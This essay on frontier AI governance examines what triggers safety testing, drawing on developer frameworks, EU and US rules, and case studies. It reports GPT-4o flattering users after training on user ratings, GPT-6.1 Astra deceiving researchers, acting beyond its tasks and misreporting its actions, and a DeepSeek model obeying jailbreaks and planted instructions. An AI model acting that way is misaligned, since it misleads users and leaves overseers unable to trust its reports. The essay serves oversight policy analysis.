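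Competition makes it harder for a developer to choose caution. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI reserved the right in April 2025 to "adjust" its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. Anthropic had made a firmer public commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It gave up the unconditional form of that commitment in February 2026.

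Anthropic defends the change by arguing that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company stops while others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This may well be true, but it is a poor basis for a trigger because a company would have to judge its rivals' models and safeguards before it knew its own obligations to the public. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to do so.

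In its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model in only two situations. If Anthropic clearly leads the field, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions match theirs. Neither promise applies if one rival is close behind and careless, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

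Even a candid developer judges itself when it sets its own testing deadlines. Anthropic's first policy required a round of tests every three months, and in 2024 the company finished one round three days late. The policy's public update page still includes the company's admission and its remedy, which was to lengthen the interval to six months (Anthropic, 2026). The change was sensible, since the short deadline had pushed teams towards frequent tests instead of good ones. But Anthropic set the new deadline itself and didn't need any outsider's consent.

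Self-imposed rules can still have an effect. Anthropic says it built better filters against weapons questions because its policy made them a condition of release. Its staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and an outside firm checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. These measures help most when the policy is specific enough to tell whether the company has broken it.

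### What the current frameworks require

Early frameworks had triggers that anyone with the company's figures could check. Anthropic's 2024 framework called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of improvements made after the main training run. Effective compute accounts for both the amount of computation and how efficiently the developer uses it, so doubling both produces a fourfold increase. Google DeepMind's first framework, also from 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

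Both companies have since dropped these multiples. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite also reorganised the whole policy. Anthropic had found its capability levels "far more ambiguous" than expected, governments had acted slowly, and some safeguards planned for stronger models looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

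Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since 8 July 2026, sets deadlines for reports rather than tests. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and the riskiest internal ones. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only internally, the analysis is due within 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating research.

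That 30-day period begins when the company makes its determination, not when the model is first used. If nobody at Anthropic looks closely at an internal model for two months, the 30 days for publishing an analysis still haven't started. The old multiples were crude, but they took effect without the company first having to reach an unwelcome conclusion.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still uses fixed levels, with a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each of three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology, for example, if it gives a beginner meaningfully more help in making a known biological threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI evaluates models during development and before release. It may not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that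 reaches Critical must also have safeguards during development.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Its "early warning" tests have a lower alert level, intended to flag a model before it reaches the critical one. The company then prepares a response and reviews whether its safeguards are enough.

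| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What starts an evaluation or analysis | A report due every 3 to 6 months, the release of a significantly more capable model, or a finding of greater risk in an internal one | Development of a frontier model, and plans to release it | Regular early warning tests, with a fuller review once a model reaches an alert level |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal safety and compliance councils |
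| Who can hold a release | The same two people. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparison with rivals | Company leaders, overseen by a committee of the board | The same councils |
| What the company publishes | Risk Reports with some redactions, and a system card for each major model | System cards that include test results | Model cards, and reports on tests under the framework for major models |

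A system card or model card is a developer's public report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body that elects most of Anthropic's board.

In all three columns, the people who decide work for the company or oversee it. Outside reviewers play a larger part at Anthropic than they used to, but they comment after the decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report, and the board and the trust receive it. Outside reviewers get it within a week of that and have 30 days to respond. The policy requires outside review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions, or if the trust asks for a review. A model is highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. In November 2026 the company said in a securities filing that it had met that threshold,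 based mainly on what it expected from future models.

A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that OpenAI's framework generally doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment". The events of August 2026 support the objection. At the Critical level in cybersecurity, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI wrote stricter rules, kept many Astra workloads paused and let others continue once they met the rules. That may have been reasonable, but only OpenAI judged whether the new rules were adequate. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra in September.

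OpenAI said in August that its approach had to go beyond the current framework. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to prepare structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. This would move the trigger from release to training, where the Hugging Face breach showed it was needed. OpenAI was still writing the rules. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out precautions for each stage: isolated computers during research, alignment tests (which check whether a model behaves as its developer intended) and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse at public release.

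### What EU law adds

Companies can change their own frameworks, but Article 55 of the EU's AI Act legally binds suppliers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model usually falls into this group when its training takes more than 10^25 operations. Suppliers must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including by conducting and documenting adversarial tests to find and reduce systemic risks. They must also assess the risks from developing and using the model, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model against theft and intrusion.

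Article 55 does not give a date for the adversarial testing. The Act's preamble calls for evaluation "in particular" before the model first goes on the market. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets a timetable. The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must show in some other way that it meets the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

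A signatory's timetable runs as follows:

1. It sends the Commission the notice about the compute threshold that the Act already requires.
2. It completes a safety framework within four weeks of that notice, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.
3. During development it runs lighter tests, which can be automatic, at trigger points that it has defined in the framework.
4. It completes a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market, and gives the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release.
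5. It updates the report if something seriously undermines its reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. For its most capable models, it generally does so at least every six months.

The third step comes closest to making changes to a model trigger a test. The Code suggests defining the points by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, how much computation the model uses when it runs, or what tools it has. A supplier that chose "any new tool" would have to run at least a light test before an update like Heron 2.1. But the supplier chooses the points and could leave new tools out.

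The Code also lets a supplier rely on an earlier model's results in place of new evaluations by outside testers. The new model must be "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose design and safeguards the supplier knows well, and whose risks the supplier has good reason to consider acceptable. It must score no higher than the reference on relevant short tests of dangerous abilities, apart from a negligible margin of error. The two models must also have no known difference in abilities, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk.

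Suppose a supplier compresses a model to make it cheaper. The smaller version scores lower on every test and has the same safeguards, so the exemption is reasonable. If the supplier also gives it access to a web browser, the scores may stay the same, but the new tool could foreseeably raise the risk, so the supplier should not claim the exemption.

OpenAI now keeps one document for its legal obligations and another for its own policy. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a Frontier Governance Framework, which covers California's SB 53 and the EU Code, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on compute thresholds, unlike the legal document. A distilled model that falls outside both laws can therefore still need a test under OpenAI's own policy, but only as long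 as OpenAI keeps that policy.

### GPT-4o and the testers who thought it felt off

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The company had trained the new version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

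According to the account OpenAI published on 2 May, the update did well in automatic evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each version before launch thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and did not name flattery as the problem. OpenAI had no launch test that measured flattery. It had to decide whether a few testers' unease outweighed the good results, and it chose to launch the update.

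By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong with the model. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the model's previous version on Monday. It later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression rather than a score.

The event, the criterion and the initiator all worked, since an ordinary update led to tests of the right version before release. The definition of "tested" failed because it left out flattery, the fault that mattered. Human testers partly made up for the gap, but nobody had settled beforehand how much their doubts should count, so the decision rested on the evidence that was easiest to chart. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, updated nine days before the launch, would not have helped, because flattery is not one of the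 dangers it tracks.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the late report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, first to developers and paying subscribers. Within a week, free users of the Gemini app could try it too. Google described the model as its most intelligent, but published no model card with it. In 2023 Google had promised the White House that it would publish safety reports for significant new models.

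In early April Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the release was experimental, and that Google had already done safety testing and adversarial red-teaming. Google published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Experts complained to TechCrunch that the card had little detail and did not mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework.

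If Doshi's account is right, Google tested the model on time, but for three weeks nobody outside the company could check what the test had covered. The public record came late because Google treated "experimental" as a stage before release, although the public was already using the model.

When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025, it instead disputed whether the model met the criterion for a report, telling TechCrunch that none was coming because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has left developers less room to make either argument about models above its compute threshold.

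### Claude Mythos Preview and the limited release

Early signs in training suggested that Claude Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. According to the model's system card, Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour alignment review before its staff began using an early version widely. The company wanted some assurance that the model would not damage its internal systems. A day is short for such a review, but it meant that the model was tested before internal deployment, a stage that developers can easily treat as informal.

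Further testing showed that the model could find and exploit serious flaws in all major operating systems and web browsers. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. It gave access to a group of technology companies and other organisations so they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools.

Each step led to the next, and the person or group with the power to stop a general release used it. But the written policy did not require the decision. Anthropic said in the system card that its choice did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the current version sets thresholds for four dangers that do not include cyberattacks. Anthropic relied on its own judgment where the policy had no criterion. A company with the same policy but less money or a closer rival could have released the model to everyone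 without breaking its own rules.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the cancelled launch

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, only about a month after GPT-6 Astra. It expected a major improvement, especially on tasks the model does without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. In internal tests, the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and to act beyond the tasks they had given it.

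Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and one of how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). The two faults are worse together, because a user who relies on the model's report may never learn that it exceeded its authorisation. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

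Every step up to the decision worked, including the two that failed in the GPT-4o case. OpenAI had tests for the behaviour that mattered, and a bad result was enough to stop a launch. The company also had a clear standard because it compared the model with its predecessor, which is easier than judging whether a model is dangerous in absolute terms. But if each model only has to be about as good as the last, risk could still grow in small steps, so developers also need a fixed minimum.

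This is good evidence that a developer can act against its own commercial interest, but OpenAI sacrificed less than it might have. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it had new products to sell while it fixed the problem. The decision would have been harder for a company whose only new model had failed the same tests.

The record is the weakest part of the process in this case. SB 53 requires a public report when a model is deployed. If the model is cancelled, the law does not require OpenAI to publish the test results that stopped the launch, even though other developers could learn from them.

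## When someone outside the developer starts the test

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra based on its own tests and judgment. An outside tester has less reason to be lenient, because it loses nothing if the launch is late. But outsiders can't run a model before release without the developer's help, so a government agency or hired verifier can have the right to start a test and still wait weeks for access. Customers and independent researchers can often start when they like, but usually only once the model is on sale.

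### Government testing by agreement

A government can know things about threats that no company knows. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June, Khan (2026) lists the government's advantages as classified intelligence, specialists in biological and nuclear defence, and secure computers. But Khan adds that US agencies have no workable arrangements for bringing this knowledge into model tests, and that they lack the developers' access, methods and staff.

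CAISI gets its access through agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the two oldest, with Anthropic and OpenAI, now rest on memorandums of understanding updated to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and President Trump's AI action plan. Memorandums of this kind usually record what both sides intend to do, and courts rarely enforce them. A developer that released a model without showing it to CAISI would damage a useful relationship but would not break a federal testing law, because Congress hasn't passed one.

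CAISI is also small. According to a Q&A from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), its appropriation was $15 million when the draft Great American AI Act proposed giving it $100 million a year and letting it pay technical experts above the normal government scale. A frontier developer can spend more than $15 million on a single training run.

An agency that is independent of developers may still depend on politicians. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although CAISI is an independent division of the Commerce Department. Informal reporting doesn't have to change any test result, but it gives political staff a chance to hear about a bad result early and press the testers about it without leaving much of a record.

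### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409 set up a separate route through the security agencies. The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave them 60 days from 2 June 2026 to design a process with these steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The government measures the model's hacking ability with a classified set of benchmarks.
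3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether the model reaches a threshold, after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

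Every step is voluntary, and for an unreleased model the process can't begin until the developer asks. The 30 days come before release to the partners, so if a developer gives its partners the model six weeks before the public launch, the government could start testing about ten weeks before that launch.

The threshold covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a dangerous biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not count as a covered model. Developers also can't check a model against the threshold in advance, because the benchmarks are secret. They are secret for good reason, since a published list of hacking tasks would show attackers what US agencies worry about, and developers could train their models to pass. But secrecy also makes it harder for anyone to notice that a benchmark is badly designed.

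The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers' money, and they already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Government officials would still make the final decision.

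This would probably catch technical errors. It would do less to correct a threshold set in the wrong place, because the Pentagon sponsors many of these centres and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. An assessor may find it easier to tell a sponsor that a benchmark has a bug than that the whole policy is too lax.

Like the benchmarks, the voluntary framework was kept secret. The White House finalised it in August but had still not published it on 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported. By then federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the missing details, amid allegations that the administration could be using the framework to hide corruption, according to Hale (2026). The failure to publish doesn't prove corruption, but outsiders can't rule it out without seeing the framework.

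### Voluntary on paper

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Yet *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) says that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

The remark was made in passing, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it doesn't contradict the order. The order denies officials a legal power to hold back a model, but they can still ask a developer to wait, and a company that sells to the government and hopes for favourable rules has good reasons to agree.

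A dispute over British testing shows how much influence a government request can have. The Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) before release. If a developer complied, US agencies could test its unreleased models but UK AISI could not. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which carries Reuters' account, described developers as now free to share models without "running afoul" of the administration, even though the administration had only made a request.

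The dispute also exposed a weakness in testing by invitation. UK AISI could lose its early access through no fault of its own, even if no developer wanted to exclude it. Losing a second tester matters because two teams with different methods are likely to find different faults.

If developers now need tacit approval, they face a licensing system without the safeguards that make licensing fair. They can't read the standard, and if officials ask for more time, they have no formal refusal to challenge in court. The public can't tell whether a model was released because it passed or because its developer was on good terms with the White House.

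### The accord of 29 September

The White House also persuaded companies to hire outsiders themselves. On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord with President Trump (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator is then to make its own assessment, and an independent board committee is to receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

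The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on some deadlines with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

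The auditors don't have to finish by any set date. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, release a new model in January and receive the auditor's first findings in the summer without missing a deadline. The auditor's job is to assess the company's controls, which might not involve attacking a model.

The accord and the CAISI agreements cover different sets of companies. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but are not among CAISI's five partners. The public therefore has to work out which voluntary promises apply to which model.

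### What the EU can demand

Unlike CAISI, the EU's AI Office has the legal power to demand access to a model. The Office is the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate a model to check whether the supplier is complying with the Act, when the information it has requested is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

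The AI Office must consult a board of national representatives before an evaluation. It can appoint outside experts to conduct it, and the Commission can demand access to the model through the supplier's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A supplier that refuses can be fined. If the evaluation reveals a serious systemic risk, the Commission can require the supplier to reduce it, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

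The AI Office's August requests for information are a natural first step toward an evaluation, because gaps in a supplier's answers can justify one. A supplier also has more reason to answer fully when it knows that the AI Office can examine the model directly.

But Article 92 only permits the AI Office to evaluate a model. No release, update or compute total obliges it to begin. The office has to hear about a problem and decide that it deserves the time of its limited staff. The scientists' alerts give people outside the Commission a formal way to raise a concern, but they don't automatically start an evaluation. For routine releases, the EU still relies on suppliers to test their own models.

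### Models that anyone can download

CAISI has agreements with American companies but no similar arrangement with Chinese developers. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, though, so CAISI can download a model and start testing it without asking anyone.

CAISI tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in an evaluation that NIST published in September 2025. It ran the models on its own computers and compared them with American ones. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals), compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on that model were also, on average, 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

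In a test of this kind, the developer can't steer the testers or give them a specially prepared version. The drawback is that people around the world may have copied the weights by the time CAISI publishes its results, so CAISI can warn users and buyers but can't prevent the release.

CAISI's political brief is another reason for caution. Trump's AI action plan includes both evaluations of Chinese models and efforts to help American AI win foreign customers, so CAISI could be tempted to choose tests on which American models do well. Open weights provide a partial check because sceptical researchers can run the same tests on the same model.

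Publishing a model's weights would make a good trigger, because it happens in public on a known date and the tester needs no permission. CAISI currently chooses which models to examine. A rule could instead require it to run a short set of tests on any downloadable model that scores near the frontier, and a longer set if the results are worrying.

### Licensed independent verifiers

Unlike a government agency, which has to cover every developer, a private verifier can work inside one company for months. A verifier with standing access could start testing when an internal model suddenly improved, long before an agency heard about it. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff called "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas for regulation.

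The July text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows what a licence might involve. An applicant would submit a plan that names its benchmarks and methods, explains how they would keep up with new technology, and lists its staff's qualifications. The applicant would also have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would grant licences and could revoke them, for example if a verifier's methods became obsolete.

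The most useful rule would revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risk. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make, so it would have a reason to put bad findings in writing.

The verifier has to judge something much vaguer. The bill defines acceptable protection as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A red team can find out whether a model helps with a weapon, but it has no special knowledge of how much good the model will do for medicine or business. A verifier that wanted to please its client could always assume larger benefits.

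The main weakness is money, because a verifier that a developer chooses and pays may worry about losing the contract. AI safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies select, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). The federation wants a clearinghouse to provide accreditation and funding, which would make verifiers somewhat less dependent on developers.

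Experimental evidence from another industry suggests that such distance helps. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial in which some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

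The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. An AI test is also harder to repeat than a smoke measurement. Still, random assignment and a central fund would be easy to copy. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so the obstacle is more likely to be a shortage of qualified verifiers than the administrative work.

### Four proposals for US law

By early December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress. Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act without Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-led the original. Three House members had published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), followed by a discussion draft. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried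 by Targeted News Service. Anthropic had also been circulating its own draft, which Politico obtained in October, but none of the four proposals is law.

| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version compared | Bill text of 22 July, with the December revision where noted | Discussion draft, December | Bill announced on 3 December | Leaked draft, October. Anthropic has promised changes |
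| What starts a test | No single event. A verifier assesses the largest developers continuously | A plan to deploy a model, inside or outside the company | A plan to release a model | The passage of time, since evaluations are periodic |
| Who runs it and who pays | A licensed verifier that the developer retains. The revision also relies on verifiers | Government evaluators based inside the company | An independent verification organisation | An evaluator that certifies itself. The developer may pay, but not according to the result |
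| Does internal use count? | Yes, for risk reports and emergency orders | Yes, the test comes before internal deployment | The approval requirement concerns release | The government could seek to block a model's use as well as its release |
| Who can block a release | The Commerce Secretary, by temporary emergency order | The Commerce Secretary | The government, by withholding approval | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |

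The SAFE and MONITOR proposals tie the test to an event that a developer can't easily overlook. Periodic evaluation, as in Anthropic's draft, is a weaker trigger because a model finished just after one evaluation might reach the public well before the next. The FRONTIER Act avoids fixed gaps between evaluations by giving the verifier access at any time, but it leaves the verifier to decide when a new model needs a new review. The act also requires the verifier to assess a developer's safety framework, governance and precautions, so the amount of red-teaming would depend on the methods in the verifier's plan.

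The July text would also have covered very few companies. A developer would have needed a verifier only if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Like California's revenue test, these thresholds could miss a company with a very capable model and modest sales.

The FRONTIER Act comes closer than most rules to covering updates. Its definition of a "substantial modification" includes releasing a model's weights, allowing a new kind of fine-tuning and adding a new feature. Heron's new email tool sounds like a new feature, but the change counts only if it "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. That is rather circular, since the definition is meant to tell a developer when it has to act. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write clearer criteria. A substantial modification would lead to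 a public report but wouldn't automatically start a test.

The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the July version's procedure for blocking a model. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full written one. Renewing the 90-day order would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

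According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic's draft has the same 72-hour limit, but the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and it would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects to the draft because it doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

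One reason to have a judge decide first is that an official with the power to stop any model could use it against a company that had annoyed the president, and a court is harder to pressure. But a court may take too long if the developer is about to publish weights, because a later ruling can't bring them back. An order under the FRONTIER Act, which a court reviews afterwards, protects the developer almost as well and lets the government act in time.

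Hashim also criticises the draft for letting evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicts that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". That seems likely, because the draft has no licensing standard to stop them. A rule against paying by result doesn't help much when a developer can choose another evaluator next time.

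An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represents the company's Advanced AI Framework, published in June. Khan describes that framework as resembling aviation safety rules, with a government that can block or reverse deployments that fail a test. Under the leaked draft, the government would have to go through a court to block a deployment after a failed test, so the draft seems weaker than the framework Khan describes. After criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Its head of federal affairs said the section on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

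Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the bills in Congress, and it has the clearest trigger. Its weakness is that most of its measures would not start for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. At the pace OpenAI planned for its Astra models, a developer could release many models before the first required test.

Both the July FRONTIER text and Anthropic's draft would let the government block a release only when the danger is extreme. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) gives Anthropic's threshold as death or injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the FRONTIER Act's figures are almost the same. Neither would let the government stop a release because a model flattered its users or leaked their email, so outside testing for those faults would have to be triggered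 some other way.

### If the agency misses its deadline

OpenAI's June proposal would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a model, however, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to evaluate their models.

Suppose CAISI has 30 days to test a model before the developer can release it, a test takes one team 21 days, and CAISI has two teams. If five developers submit models on the same day, the teams finish two models on day 21 and two more on day 42, and then start on the last. On day 30, three of the five developers can release models that CAISI has not finished testing, without anyone breaking the rule. A developer with something to hide could exploit this by submitting its model when rivals do.

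The deadline is still useful because, without one, an understaffed agency could delay a product for months by failing to act, and a hostile official could do the same on purpose. Such a delay is much harder for a developer to challenge in court than a refusal.

US merger law deals with a similar problem. Companies planning a large merger must usually notify the government and wait 30 days, but officials can extend the wait by asking for more information. A testing law could set a similar waiting period that starts only when the testers have working access to the final version, so that a slow handover doesn't use up their time. It could allow one extension, with written reasons. If the agency still hadn't finished, the developer could release the model to a limited group of customers but not publish its weights.

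More money would help more than any of these rules. In the example, three more teams would eliminate the queue. Khan points out that there are only about five frontier developers, and that government-run tests might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. Congress would also have to decide which updates require a test, because five developers can produce far more than five versions a year.

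### Customers who test before they buy

A customer knows how it plans to use a model, which the developer can only guess. Suppose a law firm considering buying Heron 2.1 sets up an inbox of invented client letters, turns on the email tool and asks a tester to steal the letters. The tester finds the inbox leak. The firm can refuse the product without relying on a compute threshold or a regulator, and the prospect of losing the sale gives the developer a reason to fix the fault.

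Governments are large customers and can require their own agencies to run such tests. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memo M-25-21, which requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it. This includes AI whose output is a main basis for decisions about people's rights or safety. An agency that can't see a product's code or data must test it another way, such as by sending it queries and studying the answers. Like the EU's high-risk rules, this trigger depends on how the product is used, so it can cover small models too.

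OpenAI's June proposal also includes a procurement gate, which would make government purchases depend on safety requirements. Khan counts it among the parts that rely on evaluation methods nobody has developed yet. Buyers can still begin with simple questions about which version the seller tested, which tools were switched on during the test, and whether they may see the report.

The main weakness of customer testing is that buyers look only for risks to themselves. The law firm has no reason to test whether Heron helps with biological weapons, because that danger would fall on strangers. If it finds the email fault, it may quietly choose another product, and the next customer buys Heron without knowing. Small customers often can't afford a tester, so they can only copy what larger buyers do, which works badly if those buyers keep their results private.

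A customer's test also goes out of date when the seller changes the product. The contract can require the seller to give notice before adding a tool or removing a safeguard, and to allow the customer time to test again. It should also give written permission for the customer's test attacks, because a seller's standard terms may forbid attempts to get around its safeguards.

### Researchers nobody asked

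Independent researchers look for faults that no contract mentions. They are numerous, have different interests and languages, and don't need a developer to agree that a question is worth asking. They could have noticed GPT-4o's flattery without a launch test that measured it. Their main weaknesses in starting tests are that they usually get access to a model only after release and that attacking it can get them into trouble.

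The most common problem for outside testers is losing their accounts. A developer may suspend someone who sends hundreds of prompts about weapons, since a careful researcher and a criminal can look the same in the logs. Testers also face legal risk under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. A company might argue that someone who broke its terms had no authorisation. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits, and it is less clear that it protects someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias, which isn't a security flaw in the usual sense.

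US copyright law adds another uncertainty because it restricts breaking digital locks. Researchers asked for an exemption for work on AI bias and similar harms, but in October 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against it. The Office reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control over access to their systems, not from the ban on breaking locks. That may be right as a matter of copyright, but the difficulties remained.

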